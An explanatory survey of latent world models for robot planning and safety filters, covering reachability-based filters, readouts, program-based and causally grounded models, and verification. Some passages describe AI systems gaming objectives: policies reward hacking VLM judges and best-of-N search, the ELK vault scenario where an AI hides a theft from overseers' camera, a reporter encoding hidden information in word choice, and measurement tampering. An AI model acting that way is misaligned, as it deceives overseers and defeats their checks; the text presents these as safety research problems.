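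2. They marked by hand the pictures that showed a spill, and trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ to be positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. Its loss penalises any safe state that scores below a small margin $\delta$ and any failure that scores above $-\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{safe}} \max\big(0,\, \delta - \ell(z)\big) + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{failure}} \max\big(0,\, \delta + \ell(z)\big)$$

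3. The classifier recognises a spill only once sweets are on the table, which is too late. The researchers therefore computed a second function, the safety value $V$, which is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does next:

$$V(z) = \min \Big\{ \ell(z),\; \max_{a} V\big(\mathrm{pred}(z, a)\big) \Big\}$$

4. Fifteen times a second, the predictor computes the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If its value is above 0.3, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise the arm takes the action that a separate safety policy chooses to keep $V$ as high as possible.

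The equation in step 3 comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory used to find the states from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the arm has just jerked the bag upwards but nothing has fallen out yet, so $\ell$ is 0.8. If the best available action leads to a state with value $-0.1$, the current state's value is the smaller of 0.8 and $-0.1$, which is $-0.1$. Because the equation takes a minimum over time instead of a sum, good steps can't make up for a failure. It also has no fixed horizon, so in principle it covers failures that a 25-step plan would miss, such as a door that swings open 100 steps later.

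Nobody can solve the equation exactly for latent states with about 98,000 numbers. Reinforcement learning inside the world model approximated $V$ and the safety policy instead, so the robot didn't have to spill more sweets while it learned.

The filter was tested on a bad policy. The policy had been trained on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so it had not learned to avoid spills. On its own it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts, often most of the bag. With the filter it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. A good policy lost one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

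In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling still knocked a block over in 36% of 50 attempts. The filter cut this to 20% and raised the share of successful lifts without a fall from 64% to 80%.

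A third task, steering a simulated car around an obstacle, was simple enough to solve exactly. Using only camera images and the car's heading, the filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable. A filter with access to the car's true position did so from 246. Working in latent space therefore made the filter only slightly less reliable here, but the training data covered every action the car could take. When the researchers left out right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

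The Skittles filter also worked on green and purple bags and on a black tablecloth, although it was trained only on red bags on a wooden table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the training bags, but the predictor had never learned how they move. In that case, even a perfect spill classifier would not have helped, because the predicted states it received would have been wrong. The researchers give no formal guarantee, since the predictor, the classifier and the approximation of $V$ can each be wrong.

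### Forbidding a state by showing a picture

The Skittles filter enforces one limit, and a new limit requires a new safety value. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained a filter that accepts a picture of the forbidden state at run time. Their robot sweeps small objects across a table with a brush, and a user can forbid a region by supplying a photograph of the objects in it.

When a picture specifies what is forbidden, the agent normally avoids everything in it. To prevent this, AnySafe trains a projector, a small network that maps each latent state to a vector in which only the relevant feature should count. For the sweeping task, the researchers trained it on pairs of pictures labelled with how closely the objects' positions matched. The filter treats a state as a failure if the cosine similarity between its projected vector and that of the forbidden picture is above a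 threshold. During training, the researchers used randomly chosen pictures from the recordings as the forbidden state, so that the safety value learned to take the picture as an input.

In a simulated car task, AnySafe classified 8% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4% for a filter trained on a single fixed obstacle. Without the projector, using the similarity of the raw latent states, it misclassified 48%. Agrawal and colleagues also gave the sweeping robot a forbidden region between two regions for which they had trained fixed filters. AnySafe classified the new region as forbidden, but none of the fixed filters did.

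Projected vectors can't replace the full latent state as the filter's input. When the filter received only projected vectors, the share of car runs that stayed safe fell from 92% to 50%, because the projector had kept the car's position but discarded its heading. The heading doesn't affect whether the car is currently in a forbidden place, but it determines where the car will be next.

AnySafe's users can choose any picture that resembles the training data, but the training labels determine which feature of the picture is forbidden. This projector compares positions, so a photograph of a broken glass would forbid objects from lying where the pieces lie, and an intact glass in the same spot might count as a violation. Forbidding breakage would require labeling examples of it and training another projector.

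### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Training recordings seldom show every way to fail. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without any recordings of a car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted such a drive, its images showed the car jumping out of the region to a safe place. This kind of error is especially harmful because the equation for $V$ takes the maximum over actions, so one wrongly predicted escape is enough to make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable.

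Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state from the same recordings. The networks tend to agree where there was plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. If $u$ measures their disagreement, the new margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min \big\{ \ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u) \big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, so any prediction with disagreement above $\varepsilon$ counts as a failure.

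In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Across 1,000 attempts, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter intervened about five times as often as the ordinary one, and the share of attempts that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the uncertainty-aware filter let a person tilt and pull blocks but stopped erratic movements.

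Disagreement between networks is an imperfect warning sign because networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues also note that predictions can be imprecise even in familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the prediction error from new observations while the robot is working, and using that estimate to lower an overconfident safety value.

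### When the latent state lacks the danger

A readout can't recover information that the encoder never received or discarded. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) demonstrated this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C, but an ordinary camera shows only some melting, not the temperature. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when the world model was trained on both ordinary and infrared images, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 when the model was trained on ordinary images alone.

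The usual check would have missed the problem. A linear classifier on the encoded ordinary images labelled 87% of test examples correctly, which sounds adequate. But most examples were safe, and when Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe examples equal weight, accuracy fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. They recommend estimating the mutual information between the image $X$ and the safety label $Y$:

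$$I(Y; X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. Ordinary images removed about 22% of the uncertainty, and infrared images removed 80%.

They then trained a world model that received only ordinary images but also had to predict the infrared ones. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. Unlike the first filter, it had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

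In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A camera shows a spill only once it happens. The camera-only model gave a probability of failure below 20% for more than half of the movements that then spilled rice. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues compensated by lowering the probability at which the filter intervenes, until it would let through only about 12% of spills. In new trials with a full bottle, both filters let the arm spill rice 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%, so the lack of touch data made the robot much less useful.

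### How many safe actions a filter refuses

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the share of safe actions that a filter must refuse in order to block the dangerous ones. They sorted recorded moments into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block all ten to block the dangerous one. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. It is also the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while blocking every recorded dangerous action, because it must refuse every mixed cell but can accept every cell that contains only safe actions.

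The researchers tested three ways of using safety labels in a simulated task where a ball had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The ball braked whenever an action was refused. Real filters make finer distinctions than one decision per cell, so the researchers also trained a classifier for each design. They set its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to bound the error rate. The threshold was the 11th lowest of the classifier's danger scores for 598 dangerous actions. A new dangerous action drawn in the same way then has at most an 11 in 599 chance, just under 2%, of scoring below the threshold and being allowed.

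| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Labels added to the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on the labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of all dangers, as intended. But the filter that used the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the dangers caused by the block, because that state didn't record where the block was. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, although the block was visible in the images. The filter that used the separate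 encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. A filter can therefore meet its target for average error even if it can hardly distinguish one kind of danger from safety.

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of all attempts ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. This suggests that a limit doesn't have to use the planner's latent state. But this encoder checks one action at a time from the current image, so it can't score the later states of a plan without its own predictor.

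These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The 2% bound holds only for actions drawn from the same random distribution as in calibration, and a planner doesn't choose its actions at random.

### Objectives stated in words

Collecting labels for every new goal is slow, and models trained on captioned videos already connect many words to what a camera sees. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, used such a model as the readout. It consists of an encoder for videos and a network $B$ that maps both encoded videos and sentences to vectors, with similar vectors for a video and a sentence that describes it. The researchers froze both parts and trained a predictor to compute the encoding of the video that would follow an action. The cost of a plan is then

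$$c(\hat z) = -\cos\big(B(\hat z),\, B(\text{instruction})\big)$$

where the second vector also takes the current picture into account. The training recordings needed no descriptions in words.

The planner succeeded in 87% of 288 simulated tasks with new instructions and images. Ten policies that follow text instructions, fine-tuned on recordings from the same training tasks, averaged 22%. They carried out the movements well but often chose the wrong cube or destination. In another simulation, the planner used a goal sentence to choose among 16 ready-made movements and completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC used a goal photograph to choose among the same movements and completed 25 trials, picking the wrong object or destination in all 45 failures.

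However, the sentence's effect depends on the frozen network that processes it. Li and colleagues replaced the predictions with encodings of what happened, so any remaining failures came mostly from the readout. Success was 93% with the network they had chosen, 88% with another of similar size, 33% with a smaller version of the chosen network, and 0% with an older type of video encoder. The instructions and the formula were the same in all these tests, so no one could have predicted the differences by reading them.

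Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, make more of the objective visible by splitting it into questions. Their model receives a picture, a series of actions and a question about the future, such as whether the red cube will have tipped over, and outputs a probability for each answer. The designer writes a list of questions $Q_i$ with desired answers $A_i$ and weights $W_i$, and the planner maximises

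$$V = \sum_i W_i \; P(A_i \mid o, a_{1:n}, Q_i)$$

Berg and colleagues start from the idea that any desired outcome can be expressed as a set of yes-or-no questions. Such a list is easy to read, argue about and extend, and it can express a prohibition that no single picture could. Readers can also see what the designer left out, such as a vase that the objective doesn't protect because no question mentions it.

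On simple simulated tasks, such as reaching a block, the planner succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts. On harder tasks, the researchers used the questions to improve actions proposed by an ordinary policy, which raised average success from 14% to 82% in one environment and from 45% to 76% in another. The model answered 93% and 97% of test questions correctly in the two environments, and 88% in both when the scenes contained new combinations of colours. It learned from answers that a program computed from the simulator's exact state. No such program exists for real scenes. General vision-language models could take its place, and they answered correctly 87% to 92% of the time.

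Other systems translate the words into a target and then train a policy to reach it. *GenRL* (2024) turns a sentence or a video into a sequence of target latent states. In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) map the prompt to a single goal state and reward the policy for reducing the estimated number of steps to it. On 19 simulated tasks, FOUNDER's average score was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for GenRL. When the researchers rewarded cosine similarity to the goal state instead, the average fell to 0.52, and the score for making a simulated cheetah run fell from 0.81 to 0.21. They attribute such failures to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task. In both systems people can still read the prompt, but the trained policy acts without consulting an explicit objective. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) keeps the search and describes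 the predicted futures in words, so people can read the plans. However, a trained critic measures how far each future is from the goal.

A general vision-language model can make crude mistakes as a judge. *RoboReward* reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel while the gripper was still holding it in the air. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on such judgements earned increasing predicted reward without ever completing the task. *VLAW* (2026) reduces false successes by accepting a "yes" only if the judge gives it a probability above 0.8. A stricter threshold helps with doubtful cases but not with confident mistakes, and a search over many plans tends to find plans that the judge wrongly scores highly. For example, in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the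 predicted score kept rising with more candidates while the true score fell.

### What is true and what a labeller would believe

Better sensors, more labels and larger networks would reduce most of these errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes one that could remain even with all three improvements.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many mechanisms. It uses a predictor that computes what the camera will show after any series of actions, and it searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. One such series might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted video would show the diamond in place, but the predictor may still represent the theft in its latent state, since it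 had to work out what would happen in order to predict the video.

The obvious remedy is to train a readout, which the report calls a reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the latent state. People supply the answers for cases they are sure about. At least two functions fit those answers:

$$\varphi_{\text{true}}(z) = \text{whether the diamond is there}$$
$$\varphi_{\text{human}}(z) = \text{whether a person who watched the video would believe it is there}$$

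The report calls the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. If the labellers were right about every training example, the two functions agree on all of them and have the same training loss. They disagree about the thief's screen, but the labellers are fooled by it too and can't supply the correct answer, so more examples of the same kind don't help.

The Skittles classifier has a mild version of this ambiguity. Its labels fit both a function that detects sweets on the table and one that detects sweets a labeller would notice in the picture. These functions give different answers if a sweet rolls behind the bag, but people can walk around the table and correct the label. The wax experiment went further by taking its labels from an infrared camera rather than from someone's impression of the ordinary image. The ambiguity becomes serious when the predictor models something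 that no available check reveals.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu test each proposed solution by looking for a conceivable case in which training would still produce the human simulator. Their first proposals improve the labels, for example by giving people AI assistants that help them understand more of what the predictor represents. People can then label more cases correctly, but if the predictor still represents some trick that the assisted labellers don't understand, a readout that simulates those labellers fits all of their answers.

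Other proposals would make the human simulator harder to learn. One is to penalise complicated readouts, because simulating a person sounds more complicated than looking up a fact. This could fail if the predictor's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them takes more machinery than imitating a person's judgement, particularly if the predictor already contains a model of people. Another is to penalise slow readouts, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is. But translating a very foreign representation could also take longer than roughly imitating human reasoning.

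Another idea is to reward the readout when its answers help a second AI predict what happens in the vault. True answers contain useful information about hidden events that a fooled person's beliefs lack. However, a readout could give the answers a person would expect and encode the useful information in its choice of words.

The report leaves the problem open. Its counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would. Whether a diamond is present is a simple, useful fact, and a network might well represent it in a form that a small readout learns first. Whether networks do so is partly an empirical question, and most experiments on it have used language models.

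Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trained a readout to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to one and are not both near a half:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

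Truth has this structure, and the resulting readout was on average more accurate than the models' own answers. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that arbitrary yes-or-no features can satisfy the same loss. When they added irrelevant words to the statements, the method often found a readout for which word was present. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could find a readout for her opinion instead of the truth, which is close to the failure in the vault example.

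Supervised readouts have done better in a test with a known answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained readouts on prompts where the models answered correctly, then applied them to the "Bob" prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the performance lost to the false answers, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. So a readout can track what a model represents as true even when the model's output is false. But the models had already learned the correct answers before they were trained to make errors, which probably made the truth easier to find than it would be in a predictor with unfamiliar concepts.

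The closest imitation of the vault is *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues. In its text datasets, several measurements all indicate that something happened, either because it did or because someone tampered with them. The detector has trusted labels only for easier cases. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets but still misclassified some tampering as real success.

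## World models built from variables that people can name

A readout translates a finished model's variables into terms people use. A designer can also constrain the model so that its own variables include the quantities in the objective. For example, if the latent variable $z_1$ is the cup's position, an engineer can write $(z_1 - 2)^2$ and know that it is the squared distance between the cup and position 2.

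*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) requires a model's latent numbers to correspond to physical variables and its predictions to change those numbers as the physical process would. A planner needs both, because a number that matches a cup's position in the current image is of little use if it no longer represents that position five predictions later.

### Training latents to match named quantities

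The most direct method is to measure the quantities and penalise the encoder when a chosen part of the latent state departs from the measurements. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, did this for a pole balanced on a cart, a lunar lander and a small racing car. In one version they split the latent state into a physical part $z_p$ and a visual part $z_v$, and added this term to the training loss:

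$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interp}} = \lVert z_p - \hat\mu \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average of 50 rough measurements of the true state. The researchers produced these measurements by adding errors to the true values, to imitate a sensor such as GPS that gives only an approximate range.

The predictor is also constrained to use known equations of motion, and training fits only their constants, such as masses. The learned constants came close to the true values for the cart and the lander, where those values are known.

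This approach requires someone to know the form of the equations. Physicists know them for a pole on a cart, but they would be hard to write for an open bag of sweets. Anything the equations leave out, such as objects moving in the background, ends up in the visual part, whose variables have no names. The study also tested only prediction, with a fixed controller choosing the actions, so it doesn't show how well a planner would do with an objective written over $z_p$.

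Designers can similarly supervise concepts that follow no known equation. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) gives each named concept its own group of numbers inside a world model. Another group, called the residual, holds whatever the concepts miss, because a list of concepts is unlikely to cover everything relevant. An objective written over the named groups would be readable but would give no weight to anything that only the residual represents.

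### Giving each object its own part of the latent state

Object-centred models don't need labels. Their encoder turns a picture into a handful of vectors called slots, which compete to explain different regions of the picture. Ideally, each slot ends up with one object. With $K$ slots, the usual cost for reaching a goal picture is

$$C = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat z_k - z_{g,k} \rVert_2^2$$

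If slot 2 holds the cup and slot 3 holds the lamp, an engineer could keep only the cost term for slot 2, and the lamp would no longer affect the cost. A goal picture alone can't specify that only the cup matters. The engineer could find the right slot by displaying the region each one covers. The numbers inside a slot still have no names, so a cost that depends on the cup's position but not its angle would need a readout of position from the slot.

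Slots also make planning faster. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) matched DINO-WM's performance on Push-T with about 1% as many latent numbers and planned more than eight times as fast. During training they hid the recent history of some slots, so the predictor had to use the other objects' behavior to infer how the hidden ones had moved. Hiding slots in this way raised accuracy on counterfactual questions about videos of interacting objects from 48% to 69%.

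But good planning doesn't prove that each slot matches an object, such as a cup. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) examined the slots that Causal-JEPA uses and found objects split across several of them and mixed with the background. The planner still succeeded in 85% of attempts on Push-T, though it relied on the hidden histories and the agent's measured position. With a cleaner encoder, the planner reached the same success rate without either aid.

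When the researchers trained world models on successive versions of the cleaner encoder, planning success rose with slot quality (a correlation of 0.96) and then levelled off. Even this encoder put the robot arm and its shadow in one slot in the Cube task. The shadow might therefore also affect an objective computed from that slot, such as "keep the arm away from the cup".

### Writing the model as a program

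A world model written as a program has named variables from the start. Language models can now write such programs, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect and replay them independently of the language model that wrote them. WorldCoder is an early example. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes Python functions for the state, the transitions and the reward, and the planner then runs this code without calling the language model again.

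Suppose a robot has to move a cup from 10 to 50 centimetres along a shelf, and a vase stands at 30. A tiny world model and its objective could look like this:

```python
def apply_action(state, action):
    s = dict(state)
    if action == "lift":
        s["lifted"] = True
    if action == "right":
        s["cup_x"] += 20
    if s["cup_x"] == s["vase_x"] and not s["lifted"]:
        s["vase_broken"] = True
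    return s

def cost(s):
    return abs(s["cup_x"] - 50) + 1000 * s["vase_broken"]
```

Doing nothing gives a penalty of 40, the remaining distance. Two moves to the right bring the cup to its target but push it through the vase, which gives a penalty of 1,000. Lifting the cup and then moving right twice gives a penalty of 0, so the planner chooses this plan. The objective is a single line that doesn't include the lamp, and an engineer who wants to protect a second vase can see where to add it.

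Deleting the two lines of `apply_action` that break the vase makes both routes to the target score 0. The planner then does not favor the safe route, even though the objective is unchanged.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how a rule missing from the world model affects an agent's play in a small strategy game. A language model turned a description of the rules into code, which counted as verified once it predicted every transition in a sample of random games. The description left out a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of competently played ones. Code without the rule could pass the check, and it was correct for more than 98% of the states the planner visited. Yet an agent planning with the incomplete rules won only 40% of its games against an opponent with the correct ones, compared with about 50% in a fair match.

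If a random game triggers a rule with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ random games never reveal it is

$$(1 - r)^N$$

A sample of 30 games would miss this rule 47% of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it 8% of the time. Nearly any sample would miss a rule that matters once in 10,000 games. The language model correctly encoded the rules it was given, but showing it more example transitions didn't help it infer the missing one, so someone who knows the rule has to state it.

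Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, tried to learn the rules of Atari games from recordings. Their language model writes hundreds of small programs, each about one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. Each program $i$ gives a probability distribution $p_i$ over the objects' next positions and speeds, and the world model multiplies them:

$$p(o_{t+1}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1})^{\theta_i}$$

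Training fits the weights $\theta_i$ to the recordings and removes programs whose weight is close to zero. With a demonstration of under 1,000 frames that scored no points, plus a few thousand steps of its own play, the agent fetched the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously hard game, in five of nine attempts. WorldCoder, whose single program predicted that the player could fly, never fetched the key.

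These programs, however, depend on a separate detector to turn each frame into a list of objects, and the researchers had to repair it by hand for each game. The names in the program are only as reliable as this detector, so part of the grounding problem has moved there. The finished model of *Montezuma's Revenge* is also more than 4,000 lines long. Each line is readable, but it is hard to check that together they model the game correctly. *Mind-Studio* (2026) instead uses one program per game, draws the outcomes it predicts and compares them pixel by pixel with the real game.

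A robot's plan often doesn't need exact coordinates. Some systems therefore plan with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the cup is in the gripper", and the objective is a list of statements that should be true. In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), predicates combine code with neural networks, and the system invents new ones as the robot learns. In five simulated settings, this approach needed less experience than the alternatives tested, including planning by a vision-language model, and generalized better to unfamiliar tasks.

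A neural network still decides whether such a statement is true of a picture, and it can make the same errors as any trained readout. The choice of statements can also go wrong. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a successor, a language model proposes the predicates, and the system keeps those that help it find, with little search, plans that resemble successful demonstrations. "The table is scratched" would rarely help a robot move a cup, so the system might well drop it, even if the table's owner wanted it in the objective.

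### Guaranteed Safe AI

A readable world model makes a readable objective possible, and it also lets a computer try to prove things about the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general approach to AI safety on this idea. Its three components are a world model, a safety specification that states a property the system should have, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

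In the shelf example, the specification could be that `vase_broken` stays false. A verifier could run all eight possible three-action plans and prove that the four beginning with "lift" are safe and the other four are not. Without the two lines about the vase, it would certify all eight.

Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possible outcomes. It needn't describe the whole world, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate.

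Building world models from variables that people can name is still largely a research agenda. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls learned, verifiable world models a vision and supports it with results on separate pieces, such as models with measurable abstraction error. The obvious objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of an open-ended situation, such as a hospital ward or a dinner party, and that several models of it may be reasonable.

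*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write such models. Five language models turned descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times each, with reasoning switched off. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference. The average structural agreement was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid levels that the task explicitly ruled out.

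In games, the language models mostly added structure that didn't belong. In open-ended situations, four of the five mostly left out relevant structure. Omissions are worse for a safety proof, because a verifier can't detect an outcome that the world model doesn't contain. Most of the language models also wrote a different world model when the only change to a description was naming the country.

The score also penalises legitimate choices of finer or coarser detail, so a mismatch isn't always an error. Djaffal and colleagues also didn't test plans made with these models. The results still support the objection in one respect, because agreement varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that the hard part is deciding what to include. A better programmer doesn't solve that, and a real ward has no reference model for comparison. The approach looks much more promising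 for a machine in a fenced-off cell, where engineers can list what may happen.

### Recovering variables through interventions

People wouldn't need to specify the variables in advance if training could find them. Observational data alone isn't enough to identify the true variables, but identifying them is easier if someone can set one variable at a time.

Take the latent state from the earlier example, with the cup's position $c$ and the lamp's brightness $l$. Someone fixes the lamp at 0.5 and lets the cup move. In the true coordinates, $(c, 0.5)$, one number stays constant. In a model rotated by 45 degrees, the state is

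$$\left( \frac{c - 0.5}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{c + 0.5}{\sqrt 2} \right)$$

and both numbers keep changing. A training method that expects one number to freeze during each intervention can therefore reject this model. It can't reject the quarter turn, which gives $(-0.5, c)$, because one number is constant there too. Nor can it tell whether the model measures the cup's position in centimetres or inches.

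Researchers in causal representation learning, the field that studies this, have proved general versions of the result. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows that perfect interventions, which set a variable regardless of its usual causes, can identify the hidden variables up to their order and scale. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that interventions can't remove the remaining ambiguity about labels without more direct supervision. A person can easily resolve that ambiguity with two photographs like those in the earlier cup example.

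The interventions are the hardest requirement to meet. According to *Causal Component Analysis* (2023), each hidden variable needs at least one. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) finds that one perfect intervention per variable is enough if the observations are a linear mixture of the variables. For general mixtures, which include camera images, it proves its guarantee with two per variable. A robot in a kitchen could control the lamp and the cup, but it could hardly control the weather or a guest's mood.

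Robots also seldom intervene perfectly. Pushing a tray changes where the cup on it stands, but the cup still moves with the tray. The guarantees are weaker for such soft interventions, which influence a variable without cutting it off from its causes. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews results in which each recovered variable may remain mixed with its direct causes, so the "cup" variable could partly encode the tray's position.

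The world models that planners use don't yet apply this theory. *Do-JEPA* (2026) adds interventions to LeWorldModel but doesn't try to recover causal variables from pixels, and Nam and colleagues don't claim causal identifiability for Causal-JEPA.

### Natural latents

Interventions require control over the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for variables that two models must share even if nobody has intervened.

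Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The models make identical predictions about those parts but may use different latent variables. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:} \quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\text{Redundancy:} \quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

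Mediation means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer in either of two distant regions gives the same reading, and given the temperature, the details of one region provide almost no information about the details of the other.

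The theorem assumes that Alice's latent and Bob's latent both mediate. Alice can then be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, exactly when hers is also redundant, meaning that she can compute it from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. Any information shared by $X_1$ and $X_2$ has to pass through Bob's latent. If Alice's latent is redundant, it consists of shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice has no such guarantee if she can't compute hers from each part alone.

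Wentworth and Lorell's theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. They consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Either batch nearly always shows which side the coin favours, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that any latent variable that makes the two batches independent, once its value is known, leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the favoured side, or about 0.12 bits.

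The half of the argument that is useful for specifying an objective is that any mediating latent must contain the redundant information. Suppose two cameras film the same table and each picture shows where the cup is. If a world model's latent state accounts for everything the two pictures have in common, the cup's position must be a function of that latent state, even if its coordinates are unfamiliar. The translation $\varphi$ therefore exists, but the theorem doesn't provide it, so an engineer would still have to find it.

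The assumptions can also fail. A readout can recover very little about the orientation of the robot's hand from LeWorldModel's latent state, although two pictures of the hand would both show it, so in practice the latent state may not mediate between them. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two observations become independent once a quantity that each of them determines is fixed. The guarantee is also missing in the most important case in the vault example, where a convincing screen hides the theft of the diamond, because the theft can't be determined from each camera picture.

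### What named variables cost in prediction

If any good model must contain a quantity, then requiring the model to represent it as a named variable shouldn't make predictions much worse. Predictions are more likely to get worse when the designer's list of variables omits something that affects the future, or forces the model to use a distinction that doesn't match a real difference in the world.

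Mao and colleagues compared their models, which use named variables, with two ordinary sequence models of similar size, an LSTM and a Transformer. Over 30 steps, their models predicted the true physical state more accurately, while the errors of the other two grew quickly. But their models also had the equations of motion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the variables.

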